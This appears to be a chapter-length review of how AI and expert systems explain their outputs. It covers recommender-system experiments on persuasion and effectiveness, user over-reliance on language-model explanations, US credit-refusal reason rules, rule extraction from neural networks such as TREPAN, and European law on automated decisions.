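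People often accept less than a full explanation. If Victoria has a tan, "she went to the Canary Islands" normally satisfies us, although it may have rained there and she may have used a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl call this a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that the fact, if true, was a cause. If there is a 0.9 chance that it was sunny, given her trip and her tan, the goodness is 0.9. If there is only a tiny chance that something other than oxygen fed a forest fire, "there was oxygen" has high goodness but hardly makes the fire more likely, so they measure explanatory power separately.

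The basic definition requires the listener to consider an explanation possible, but does not require the explanation to be true. Halpern and Pearl note that a truth requirement is easy to add. For a computer program, it is harder to decide what the model M should describe. If M describes the program's calculation, the causes of the advice to repot are record 212 and the missing webs, and the explanation serves transparency. If M describes the plant, the cause of the yellow leaves is a lack of air around the roots, and the explanation helps to justify the advice. The definition works for both models, so it does not determine which explanation a user should receive. It also requires a list of what the user considers possible, which few programs have.

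### Two reviews and one definition

Carmen Lacave and Francisco Díez began studying explanation because they were building Prostanet, a program for diagnosing prostate cancer, and wanted it to explain itself. Prostanet is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables such as diseases and symptoms, with probabilities attached. It uses a patient's symptoms to calculate the probability of each disease. In *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, Lacave and Díez (2002) wrote that such programs needed explanation even more than rule-based ones, because their calculations follow probability theory and don't imitate human reasoning.

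They defined explaining as exposing something in a way that the receiver understands, learns from and finds satisfactory because it meets his or her expectations. They used the same definition in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (2004), which covered MYCIN, XPLAIN and REX among others. Like van Fraassen's theory and Halpern and Pearl's, it makes what counts as an explanation depend on the listener. But it doesn't require the explanation to match what the program did, so REX's explanations could qualify as well as a faithful trace. An explanation may also meet a doctor's expectations by agreeing with a mistake.

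Both reviews distinguish three things that a program may need to explain: the model, the reasoning and the evidence. The 2002 review groups its methods by this distinction, while the 2004 review groups them by how well they adapt to different users. Explaining the model means displaying the program's knowledge, and explaining the reasoning means showing how the program got from the symptoms to a result, or why it did not reach a different one. Explaining the evidence means finding the diseases that best account for the symptoms. Research on Bayesian networks often used "explanation" in this last sense, to mean the most probable combination of values for the unobserved variables. The diagnosis is then the explanation, and the user learns nothing about how the program chose it. In 2004 Lacave and Díez remarked that nobody would call this an explanation facility in a rule-based expert system,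 because producing hypotheses is the system's purpose.

Methods for finding the most probable combination fit the reviews' own definition badly. Lacave and Díez observed that research on these methods ignored the user. Some of the methods also assigned a value to every variable, including those of no interest for the diagnosis, which Halpern and Pearl's EX3 would rule out. Pearl had worked on both ideas, and published the first method for finding the most probable combination in 1988.

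Other methods were designed to be easier to understand. One turned the network into sentences, such as "Cold very commonly (p=0.9) causes sneezing". Another expressed changes in probability in words, such as "a great deal more likely" for a fivefold increase. A later experiment found that people's choice of words depended more on the difference between two probabilities than on their ratio. The phrase may well have exaggerated a rise from 1 to 5 per cent, for example, which is fivefold but only four percentage points.

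The most useful part of the 2004 review is its comparison of expert systems with Bayesian networks. Expert systems were better at conducting a dialogue and adapting to what the user knew, while Bayesian networks had better diagrams and let users change a finding to see what happened. Neither field had borrowed much from the other. Lacave and Díez were surprised by how little research there was on explanation, and judged that most expert systems of their day gave worse explanations than MYCIN had. They were less careful with the evidence that explanation matters. The 2002 review describes Teach and Shortliffe's questionnaire as an "experiment" showing that physicians are very reluctant to accept advice they do not understand.

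### Explanation-aware computing

In 2005, some of these researchers began meeting under the name ExaCt to discuss "explanation-aware computing". The seventh meeting took place in Montpellier on 28 July 2012, as part of a European conference on AI. In the preface to its proceedings, *Explanation-aware Computing*, Roth-Berghofer, Leake and Cassens (2012) described two aims. The first was to make systems that could interact more naturally with their users or make better use of knowledge about their own processing, and the second was to guide software engineers in building systems with explanation in mind from the start.

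Most of the organisers came from case-based reasoning. Leake, whose argument for cases had influenced the Dublin group, helped edit the 2008 proceedings, and Cassens was one of the three who had proposed the five goals. The meetings also attracted work on computers built into everyday surroundings. *Explanations and Privacy in Intelligent Social Awareness Applications* (Cassens, Kofod-Petersen and colleagues, 2008), from the 2008 workshop, discussed systems that keep people aware of what others are doing. Programs often generate explanations from all the information they have, but in these systems a full answer to one person could reveal something private about another. Cassens's thesis, *Explanation Awareness and Ambient Intelligence as Social Technologies*, used theories of work and language to determine which explanations people need and when a system should offer them.

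The name "explanation-aware" never spread far beyond this community, probably for two reasons that had little to do with the quality of the work. It describes a system whose designers planned for explanation and gave the system the knowledge it needed, but from about 2012 the programs that most needed explaining were neural networks, which nobody had designed that way. "Explainable AI" also benefited from DARPA's money and publicity after 2016.

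## The MovieLens experiment: which explanations persuade and which inform

Recommender systems predict which films, books or other items a person will like. They suited experiments on explanation because researchers could show people different explanations of the same recommendation and then find out what they thought of the item. The best-known experiment took place on MovieLens, a film website run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, and measured how strongly an explanation made people want to see a film. Other researchers later checked whether people liked what they had been persuaded to choose, and found that one of the most persuasive explanations misled them.

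### Predicting a rating from other people's ratings

MovieLens used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose four people have rated films from 1 to 5, and Ana has not yet seen film D:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
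| Dev | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

On the three films they have all rated, Ben's ratings differ from Ana's by an average of 0.33, Carla's by 0.67 and Dev's by 3.33. The program keeps Ben and Carla as Ana's "neighbours" and drops Dev. To predict Ana's rating of film D, it averages the neighbours' ratings, giving more weight to the closer neighbour. If the weight is 1 / (1 + average difference), Ben gets 0.75 and Carla 0.6, and the prediction is (0.75 × 5 + 0.6 × 4) / 1.35, or about 4.6. MovieLens used the same principle, but measured similarity by correlation and used many more neighbours.

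The trace of this calculation is short and complete, but it is of little use to Ana, who has never met Ben or Carla. The table also contains nothing about the films, not even whether film D is a comedy, so the prediction is not based on any feature of the film itself.

### Twenty-one ways to recommend a film

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl distinguished two ways of explaining a recommender system's prediction. A white-box explanation describes the process: the user rates films, the system finds people with similar ratings, and it combines their opinions. A black-box explanation gives another reason to trust the result, such as how often the system has been right before, without describing the process.

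They tested 21 designs on 78 MovieLens users. Each participant imagined having a free evening and enough money for a cinema ticket, looked at a recommendation with each design in turn, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go. These are some of the average scores:

| What the user saw with the recommendation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, middling and bad | 5.25 |
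| How often MovieLens had been right in the past | 5.19 |
| Similarity to other films the user had rated | 4.97 |
| A favourite actor or actress in the cast | 4.92 |
| Detailed description of the process | 4.64 |
| No further information (two versions) | 4.53 and 4.51 |
| Graph of neighbours by rating and similarity | 4.36 |
| Number of neighbours and their average correlation with the user | 4.08 |
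| Average rating from all users | 3.94 |

The graph of ratings and similarity came closest to showing the whole computation, but it scored lower than no explanation at all. For Ana, it would have plotted Ben and Carla with their ratings of film D and how much each of them counted. The winning bar chart used the same neighbours but left out their similarity, so Ana would have seen two good ratings, no middling ones and no bad ones. This was accurate, and she could take it in at a glance. The average rating from all users had nothing to do with how the system made its personal predictions, and it came last, so fidelity to the computation was not a handicap in itself.

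The success rate came a close second, though it revealed nothing about how the system made its predictions. A record of past predictions is sensible evidence for someone deciding whether to believe a new one, and perhaps better than a list of strangers. But it supports every recommendation equally, so it cannot help anyone tell a good one from a bad one.

These scores measure persuasion. Nobody in the experiment went to see a film, and the question had no right answer, so a design that made every film sound attractive would have scored highest. Herlocker and colleagues therefore ran a second study of whether explanations improved people's actual decisions. MovieLens users received predictions with or without explanations and later reported whether they had seen the films and found them worth seeing. Among the 210 participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they decided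 correctly. The study could easily have missed a small benefit, because people choose films for many reasons outside a website's control, such as what their friends want to see. Most participants still liked the explanations, and 86 per cent of those who answered a final survey wanted MovieLens to add them. Like the physicians who put explanation at the top of their list in 1980, they were reporting what they wanted, not whether it helped them.

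### Rating the same book twice

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney, of the University of Texas at Austin, argued in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005) that a good explanation should let people predict how much they will like an item. An explanation that raises expectations too far may sell one book, but the user will be disappointed and may not trust the next recommendation.

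Their test needed two ratings of each book. A participant first rated it from the explanation alone, with the title and author hidden, and then rated it again after finding out more. Reading whole books would have taken too long, so participants read about them on Amazon instead. The closer the first rating was to the second, the better the explanation had informed them. Bilgic and Mooney compared three kinds:

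- **Neighbours:** a bar chart of similar users' ratings, modelled on the winner of the MovieLens experiment.
- **Keywords:** words from the book's description that matched the user's tastes.
- **Influence:** the books among the user's own past ratings that had done most to produce the recommendation.

Thirty-four people, mostly students, rated 53 recommendations. Their average rating was 4.49 out of 5 when they judged the books from the bar chart and 3.75 after they had read about them, so the chart led them to overestimate by 0.74. The ratings they gave particular books from the chart had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the ratings they gave afterwards. The chart made nearly all the books look good, because a system that recommends books a user's neighbours enjoyed will nearly always have a favourable chart to show.

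The other two explanations produced no average error, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If a user overrates one book by two points and underrates the next by two, the average error is zero, although the explanation misled the user both times. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also looked at the correlations. The correlation was 0.34 for keywords, which was statistically significant but modest, and only 0.16 for influence, which could have been chance.

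The weak result for influence is more surprising because this explanation had high fidelity. The system found the influential books by removing a user's ratings one at a time and recalculating the recommendation, much as Debrief had removed facts and rerun a simulated pilot's decision. Users learned something true about why the system had chosen the book, but this gave them little idea of whether they would like it, and a few words about the contents did better. The sample was small, and an Amazon page is a poor substitute for a book, so the ranking of keywords and influence is uncertain. The evidence against the bar chart is much stronger because its error was large and always likely to be in the same direction.

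### Seven aims and their conflicts

The bar chart succeeded in one experiment and failed in the next because the two experiments measured different things. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, of the University of Aberdeen, drew up a list in 2007 of seven aims that an explanation in a recommender system might serve. Two years earlier, the case-based reasoning researchers had proposed five goals based on what users wanted to know, but most of these seven describe an effect on the user, which makes them easier to test. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, define them as follows:

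| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system arrives at its recommendations |
| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the system |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to take up the recommendation |
| Efficiency | Shorten the time a decision takes |
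| Satisfaction | Make the system pleasanter or easier to use |

Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict whenever the item is a bad choice for the user, as the bar chart showed. Effectiveness can also conflict with efficiency, because a fuller description of an item takes longer to read. Transparency may raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of how the system works once they have seen it. Some aims support each other. For example, a system that helps people make good decisions will probably earn their trust in time.

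An explanation can be effective without being at all transparent. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example of a system that chooses a film by collaborative filtering and explains the choice with "It is a funny comedy." That may be just what the user needs to decide, but it has nothing to do with how the system found the film. It is a reconstructive explanation of the kind REX gave, and there seems to be little wrong with using one for this purpose.

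Tintarev and Masthoff found several studies that appeared to test effectiveness but measured something else, such as how quickly users found an acceptable item or how well the system had modelled their tastes. They also found that people minded overestimating an item more than underestimating it, especially for expensive purchases, whereas Bilgic and Mooney's measure treats the two errors as equally bad.

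They used that measure in their own experiments to test personalised explanations, which one would expect to work better than general ones. The four studies covered films and digital cameras and had 33 to 48 participants each. A general explanation gave a film's genre and some other fact, such as its average rating. A personalised one related the genre to the user's tastes and mentioned the feature that mattered most to that user, such as a favourite actor. In three studies, participants read reviews instead of trying the item, and in the fourth they watched the films.

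Personalisation made the explanations less effective, contrary to Tintarev and Masthoff's expectations, although people may have found them more satisfying. In the second film study, participants could reply that they had no opinion of the film, and they did so for 15.2 per cent of the personalised explanations but only 4.3 per cent of the general ones. One possible reason is that the explanations were short, so describing the user's preferences left less room to describe the film. Naming a favourite actor had also been among the more persuasive explanations on MovieLens, even though favourite actors can appear in bad films.

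### Paintings from the Rijksmuseum

An experiment with an art recommender called CHIP found that an explanation could affect users' trust or their acceptance without affecting both. The two look like a single aim, since people generally take advice from sources they trust. CHIP suggested works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Users rated artworks from one to three stars, and CHIP looked for others with the same properties, such as the artist, period or theme. This method, called content-based recommendation, needs descriptions of the items but no ratings from other people.

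Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust …*, compared three versions of an art recommender. The first gave no reasons. The second had a "why?" link under each recommendation, which opened a list of the properties it shared with works the user had liked. The third showed how sure the system was, as a percentage. Participants had to choose six artworks for a short talk about their own taste in art, then complete a questionnaire and an interview. The analysis covered 60 people, 22 using the first version and 19 using each of the others.

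| Measure | No reasons | "Why?" link | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended works among the six chosen (median) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 (median) | 4.2 | 4.7 | No |
| Perceived competence, from 1 to 7 (median) | 4.0 | 4.5 | No |
| Would let the system pick works for a free print | 11 of 22 | 10 of 19 | No |

People with the "why?" link accepted more of the individual recommendations, but they did not trust the system significantly more and were no more willing to let it choose for them. The confidence percentages had no significant effect on any of these measures. Participants found them hard to interpret, and one liked a work that the system was 8 per cent sure about but disliked another that it was 27 per cent sure about.

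The result for acceptance needs some caution. Cramer and colleagues excluded from the analysis anyone in the "why?" group who had never used the link. That makes sense for studying the effect of reading an explanation, but people who open such links may already be more interested in the recommendations, and the group with the plain version was not filtered in a similar way. The differences in trust and perceived competence also favoured the "why?" group, so a larger study might have found a small effect on both.

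There were good reasons for trust not to change. Participants could see at once whether they liked a picture, whereas people have to spend two hours watching a recommended film to judge it, and a poor suggestion did them no harm. The explanations also gave people reasons for doubt. Participants often liked a work for its colours, its sense of movement or a connection with their family, and CHIP's list of properties contained none of these. Some did not know what its theme "militia paintings" meant, while an art expert thought the term was too simple. In another study, reviewed by Cramer and colleagues, Wang and Benbasat (2007) found that explaining the reasoning of a digital camera adviser did increase people's belief in its competence and good intentions. That advice concerned a purchase, and people could not test it by looking at a picture.

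The "why?" link did improve understanding. The researchers compared 21 participants' interview descriptions of CHIP with how it really worked, and those with the link were more accurate. But how well the 21 thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they actually did (the correlation was 0.005). Some participants praised how CHIP used their tastes to choose which works to show them for rating, although everyone received the same works in the same order. A questionnaire that asks whether an explanation was clear may therefore reveal little about what people learned from it.

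Some users noticed that rating an Asian artwork highly brought up more art on the same theme, so they gave such works fewer stars than they thought the works deserved in order to keep seeing other kinds of art. They resorted to false ratings because they had no direct way to correct the system. In terms of the seven aims, CHIP had become more transparent without becoming properly scrutable.

*The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, gives the best argument for the "why?" link. It compared how competent users thought CHIP was with how competent it had been for them. The two were related among people who could see the reasons for its recommendations, but not among those who could not. Actual competence meant how far the properties CHIP used matched the ones people gave for liking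 their favourite works, so it measured how well CHIP modelled their taste more than the quality of their decisions. Still, the explanations seem to have helped people trust CHIP about as much as its competence warranted. An average trust score would not show this, because some users ought to trust a system less after seeing how it works.

### Testing what people learned

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami put understanding at the centre of their experiment. Their 2009 paper, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, dealt with systems that act on information from sensors, which users have not typed in and may not know about. It compared explanations that answered four kinds of question. For the plant adviser from the garden centre, they would be:

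- **Why** did it recommend stopping the water? The leaves are yellow and the soil is wet.
- **Why not** recommend carrying on? The soil is not dry.
- **How to** get the advice to stop watering? The plant needs yellow leaves and wet soil.
- **What if** the soil were dry? The user changes the soil to dry and sees what the program recommends.

More than 200 participants studied examples of a system's inputs and outputs, with one kind of explanation or none, and then took a test on how the system worked. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. "Why not" explanations led to less understanding than "why" explanations, but participants who received them still performed adequately on the test. "How to" and "what if" explanations helped understanding less than either of the other two kinds.

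The worse result for "why not" is a little odd, because van Fraassen had argued that every why-question contains a contrast, and "why not" states the contrast openly. People who are still learning how a system works may find it easier to start with what it did. Someone who already knows the system and has just had an unwelcome result may well prefer "why not". The poor result for "what if" also fits a test of beginners, who must know which inputs are worth changing before they can learn much from changing them.

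The test had right answers, unlike the MovieLens question, so it is better evidence that an explanation informed people. But the system was simple enough to learn in one session. Nobody could learn a recommender with thousands of neighbours that way, and its users have to decide whether to accept a result they cannot work out for themselves.

### Accepting wrong answers

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. A participant who chose a dull painting because of its explanation lost nothing, but the same effect could do harm in medicine or law. Cramer and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues that showed early signs of over-reliance. People who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when they should not have.

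Language models have made the problem more common, because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In their main experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model's responses, some right and some wrong. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation, whether the explanation contradicted itself, and whether the response gave sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Similarly, the bar chart of neighbours' ratings had improved people's opinion of books they would like and books they would not.

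Contradictions within an explanation and the presence of sources both reduced reliance on wrong answers. A contradiction gave attentive readers a reason to doubt the explanation. This is a useful warning when it appears, but a weak safeguard, since a model that writes more consistently can still be wrong. Sources let readers check the answer against something other than the model's own text.

Explanations do not always lead to over-reliance, however. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In a series of experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, explanations that made the answer easier to check reduced over-reliance. Explanations that took about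 as much work to check as solving the maze did not. A highlighted path is easy to check because anyone can see where it runs into a wall. Ana has no such easy check on her neighbours' ratings, and would have to watch the film to find out whether they were right.

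## Credit scoring: reasons for a refusal and rules drawn from neural networks

People who are refused a loan cannot check the lender's judgement directly, but lenders in the United States have had to give them reasons since the 1970s. Reasons are easy to find in a simple points system, which scores each fact about the applicant separately. A neural network has no such scores, and from the late 1980s researchers looked for ways to turn trained networks into rules that people could read.

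### Reasons without the scorecard

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. In *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, America's Credit Unions reminds its members that saying the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

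A scorecard awards points for each of several factors and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose a lender's card has three factors and a pass mark of 120, and an applicant called Nora scores 85:

| Factor | Most points possible | Nora's points | Average for applicants who narrowly passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 80 | 40 | 48 | 65 |
| Debts compared with income | 50 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
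| Time at current address | 40 | 15 | 34 | 35 |
| Total | 170 | 85 | 122 | 145 |

*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare Nora with the applicants who narrowly passed. She is 19 points behind them on time at her address, 10 on debts and 8 on missed payments. The lender can also compare her with all applicants. She is 25 points behind them on missed payments, 20 on time at her address and 15 on debts. If the lender states two reasons, the first method gives "length of residence" and "debts", and the second gives "missed payments" and "length of residence". Even though the lender knows everything about this model, there is no single correct list of reasons for Nora's refusal.

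The letter can also be brief. The CFPB does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without "too short". It considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. Nora therefore learns neither her points nor the pass mark. She might reasonably decide to pay off her debts and apply again, but full marks for debts alone would bring her only to 105, and full marks for time at her address only to 110. She needs both to pass, but she could not work that out from the letter.

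The CFPB is much stricter about fidelity. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. If a lender refuses an applicant mainly because of her car's age, the letter has to say so, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a debt. The same rule applies to human loan officers, whose reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record they reviewed. A reconstructive explanation like REX's would not meet this standard. But the lender does not have to justify its use of a factor, so an applicant can be as puzzled as Clancey's students were by MYCIN's rules.

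Lenders often buy a credit score from another company. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose a score they used in a refusal, with the key factors that lowered it. According to the CFPB, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal itself, since the score is only one of the numbers that went into the lender's decision.

### Looking inside a network or only asking it questions

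A lender can easily find reasons for a refusal in Nora's scorecard because it adds up separate points for each factor. In a neural network, the effect of a short time at one address may depend on the applicant's age, income and debts. The network assigns no separate points to compare with an average, so a lender cannot apply either of the CFPB's two methods directly. Later methods calculate a score for each input to a single prediction, but researchers in the 1990s mostly tried to describe the whole network.

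The commentary contains no exemption for models that are hard to explain. In August 2026, the regulation still provided ten sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, most of them for notifying applicants of a refusal or of their right to reasons. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues named the lack of transparency as a major drawback of neural networks in credit scoring.

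Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed the methods then available for extracting rules from trained networks. They warned that without some capacity for explanation, networks might never reach their full potential. Diederich (2008) later restated their aims in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, putting explanation for the user first and transparency a close second. He defined transparency as the ability to access a system's internal states and interpret them unambiguously. He also warned that converting a network into a large set of long rules would explain little more than an expert system's trace had.

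The survey divided the methods by how much of the network they looked at. Decompositional methods open the network and write rules for each of its units, the simple elements that add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. Suppose one unit in a lender's network has three yes-or-no inputs:

- a missed payment, with a weight of 4
- high debts, with a weight of 3
- a recent move, with a weight of 2

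The unit switches on when the total is above 5. A missed payment with high debts gives 7, and a missed payment with a recent move gives 6, but high debts with a recent move give only 5. The rule for this unit is "a missed payment, and either high debts or a recent move". The method does the same for every other unit, then combines the rules into one set for the whole network.

Three inputs give eight combinations to check, but 20 give more than a million. Diederich reports that the basic search grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so programmers had to use shortcuts that leave some combinations unexamined. The example also assumes that a unit is either on or off. Units in most networks also produce intermediate values, so a rule that ignores them is an approximation.

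Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and look for rules that connect the two. These methods work with any kind of network, but they cannot provide transparency in Diederich's sense because they never examine the internal states. The survey classed methods that combined both approaches as eclectic.

### How TREPAN draws a tree

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It produces a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests. Ordinary tree-building programs learn from past cases and their real outcomes, but TREPAN learns from the network's answers because it is meant to reproduce the network's decisions, including the wrong ones.

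For a network that approves or refuses loans, it would work as follows:

1. It runs all the past applicants through the network and labels each one with the network's decision.
2. It chooses the part of the tree that most needs another test. For each unfinished branch, it multiplies the share of applicants who reach the branch by the share of those on whom the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40 per cent of applicants reach, with 10 per cent disagreement, scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that only 10 per cent reach, with 50 per cent disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN works on that one first.
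3. It makes up extra applicants who would reach this branch and gets the network's decision on each. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and invented, before choosing any test.
4. It finds the single test that best separates approvals from refusals, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment. It then tries adding conditions. The test might grow into "a missed payment and high debts", and then into "at least two of these three: a missed payment, high debts, a recent move".
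5. It stops extending a branch when it is confident that nearly all the cases there get the same decision from the network. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

TREPAN's main advantage is that it can invent as many applicants as it needs. An ordinary tree-building program has fewer and fewer real cases to learn from as it moves down the tree, so it often chooses the lowest tests badly. However, TREPAN picks each of an applicant's values separately, according to how common that value is in the training data, and may well produce a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. Some of its tests may therefore reflect how the network treats applicants who could not exist.

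Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, on four data sets. One was for finding promoters, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, and another was for finding the regions of DNA that code for proteins. The other two covered heart disease and the votes of members of Congress.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Congress votes |
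|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of C4.5's tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN's tree to the network | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Average number of tests, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Average number of tests, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

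TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. This is a little surprising, since TREPAN copied a network while C4.5 learned from the real outcomes. TREPAN probably did better partly because a network can classify any made-up case, while real outcomes exist only for the cases on file.

The evidence on readability is weaker. Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted tests and conditions rather than asking people to read or use the trees. On protein coding, TREPAN's tree had ten tests containing 36 conditions, compared with 155 conditions for C4.5, and is surely easier to read. On the other three problems, TREPAN had fewer tests but more conditions, because each test could contain several. A test such as "at least two of these three" also takes more thought than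 a single yes-or-no question.

### Ninety-four per cent agreement

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote fidelity as a formula and put accuracy beside it. For a case x, let N(x) be the network's answer, R(x) the answer from the extracted rules, and h(x) the correct answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Suppose a lender's network has decided on 100 applicants, and a pedagogical method has produced one readable rule, "refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year":

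| | Network approves | Network refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule approves | 78 | 4 |
| Rule refuses | 2 | 16 |

The rule and the network agree on 78 + 16 = 94 applicants, so the rule's fidelity is 94 per cent, but a rule that approved everybody would still reach 80 per cent. The 20 applicants whom the network refused are the ones who need an explanation, and the rule agrees with the network on only 16 of them. The other four never missed a payment, so the rule would have approved them and gives the lender no reason to put in their refusal letters.

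The rule can also give the wrong reason for refusing the 16 applicants whom both it and the network refuse, because fidelity measures only whether their decisions match. Suppose six of the 16 also have very heavy debts, and the network would refuse them even if their payment records were clean. A letter based on the rule would give missed payments as the reason. These applicants might pay every bill on time for a year, apply again and get another refusal. The letter would also break the CFPB's requirement if debts were a principal reason. All six would still count as successes in the figure of 94 per cent. The lender could find the problem by changing one fact at a time and running the network again, which is how Debrief had tested the decisions of a simulated pilot.

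Diederich reports a case in which high agreement between a classifier and the rules extracted from it concealed a failure. He and his colleagues trained a support vector machine, another classifier that is hard to interpret, to recognise an emotional tone in business news from the Persian Gulf. They then fitted a decision tree to its answers on 120 articles, only eight of which had the tone. One extracted rule classed an article as having the tone if the word "estate" was frequent enough and "supply" appeared at all. The tree disagreed with the classifier on 1.7 per cent of the articles used to build it. When the researchers tested trees on articles held back from the fitting, the disagreement rose to 13.3 per cent, and the trees missed practically all the articles with the tone. Answering "no" every time would have produced only eight errors in 120, or 6.7 per cent. Diederich attributed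 the result to the shortage of positive examples. A lender that refuses few applicants would have a similar shortage of refusals, the only decisions it has to explain.

Zhou was concerned that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. If the network refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the rules either copy the refusal and lose accuracy or approve the loan and lose fidelity. On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree matched the correct answer slightly more often than it matched the network, which suits a tree meant for prediction better than one meant to explain the network.

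Zhou argued that researchers had confused two goals and were demanding rules with both high accuracy and high fidelity to the network, which is sometimes impossible. Researchers who used the network only to get an accurate, readable model had no reason to care about fidelity. For those who wanted to understand the network itself, rules more accurate than the network were a bad sign, because they could not be an account of how it behaved.

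A lender can make decisions with either the network or the rules drawn from it. If it uses the network, its refusal letters must explain the network's decisions, and imperfect rules will misdescribe some of them. Once the rules exist, the lender can instead use them without the network and take the reasons in each letter directly from the rules that led to the refusal. This would lose some accuracy. On Craven and Shavlik's four problems, replacing the network with TREPAN's tree would have lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 percentage points. That could cost a large bank a lot of money, though truthful letters may be worth the expense. Some researchers have since argued that important decisions should use only readable models.

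In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) applied rule extraction to lending and put the extracted rules into decision tables. A decision table lists each combination of conditions with the decision that follows. For TREPAN's test of two conditions out of three, the table would have eight columns, four of them marked "refuse". A loan officer could find Nora's column and see at once which changes would move her to a column marked "approve". The format is convenient for a few conditions, but every extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of columns unless some can be merged.

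Fidelity is still used as a measure, although most of the early extraction methods are not in use. Confalonieri and colleagues list it with accuracy as a typical measure for readable models that imitate black boxes. An overall fidelity figure is useful, but it should come with separate figures for the cases people will ask about and a check on whether the readable model's reasons, as well as its answers, match those of the black box.

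### The "logic involved" in European law

In Europe, the Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right to know the "logic involved" in automated processing of their data, at least for certain automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither law specified whether that meant the formula, the reasons for one decision or a general description.

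*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) reviews the dispute that followed. Some scholars derived a "right to explanation" from the GDPR, while others doubted that it existed or would be much use. The passage that explicitly mentions an explanation is in the preamble, which is not binding. Edwards and Veale warned of an "illusion of a legal right", in which companies could keep making poor automated decisions as long as they supplied some sort of explanation. Bayamlıoğlu thought the right to contest a decision should determine what people needed to know.

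The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled part of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK, a woman in Austria, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but it objected that this was a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score that, despite the refusal, indicated very good credit, and had told her that certain social and demographic data about her had received "equal weighting".

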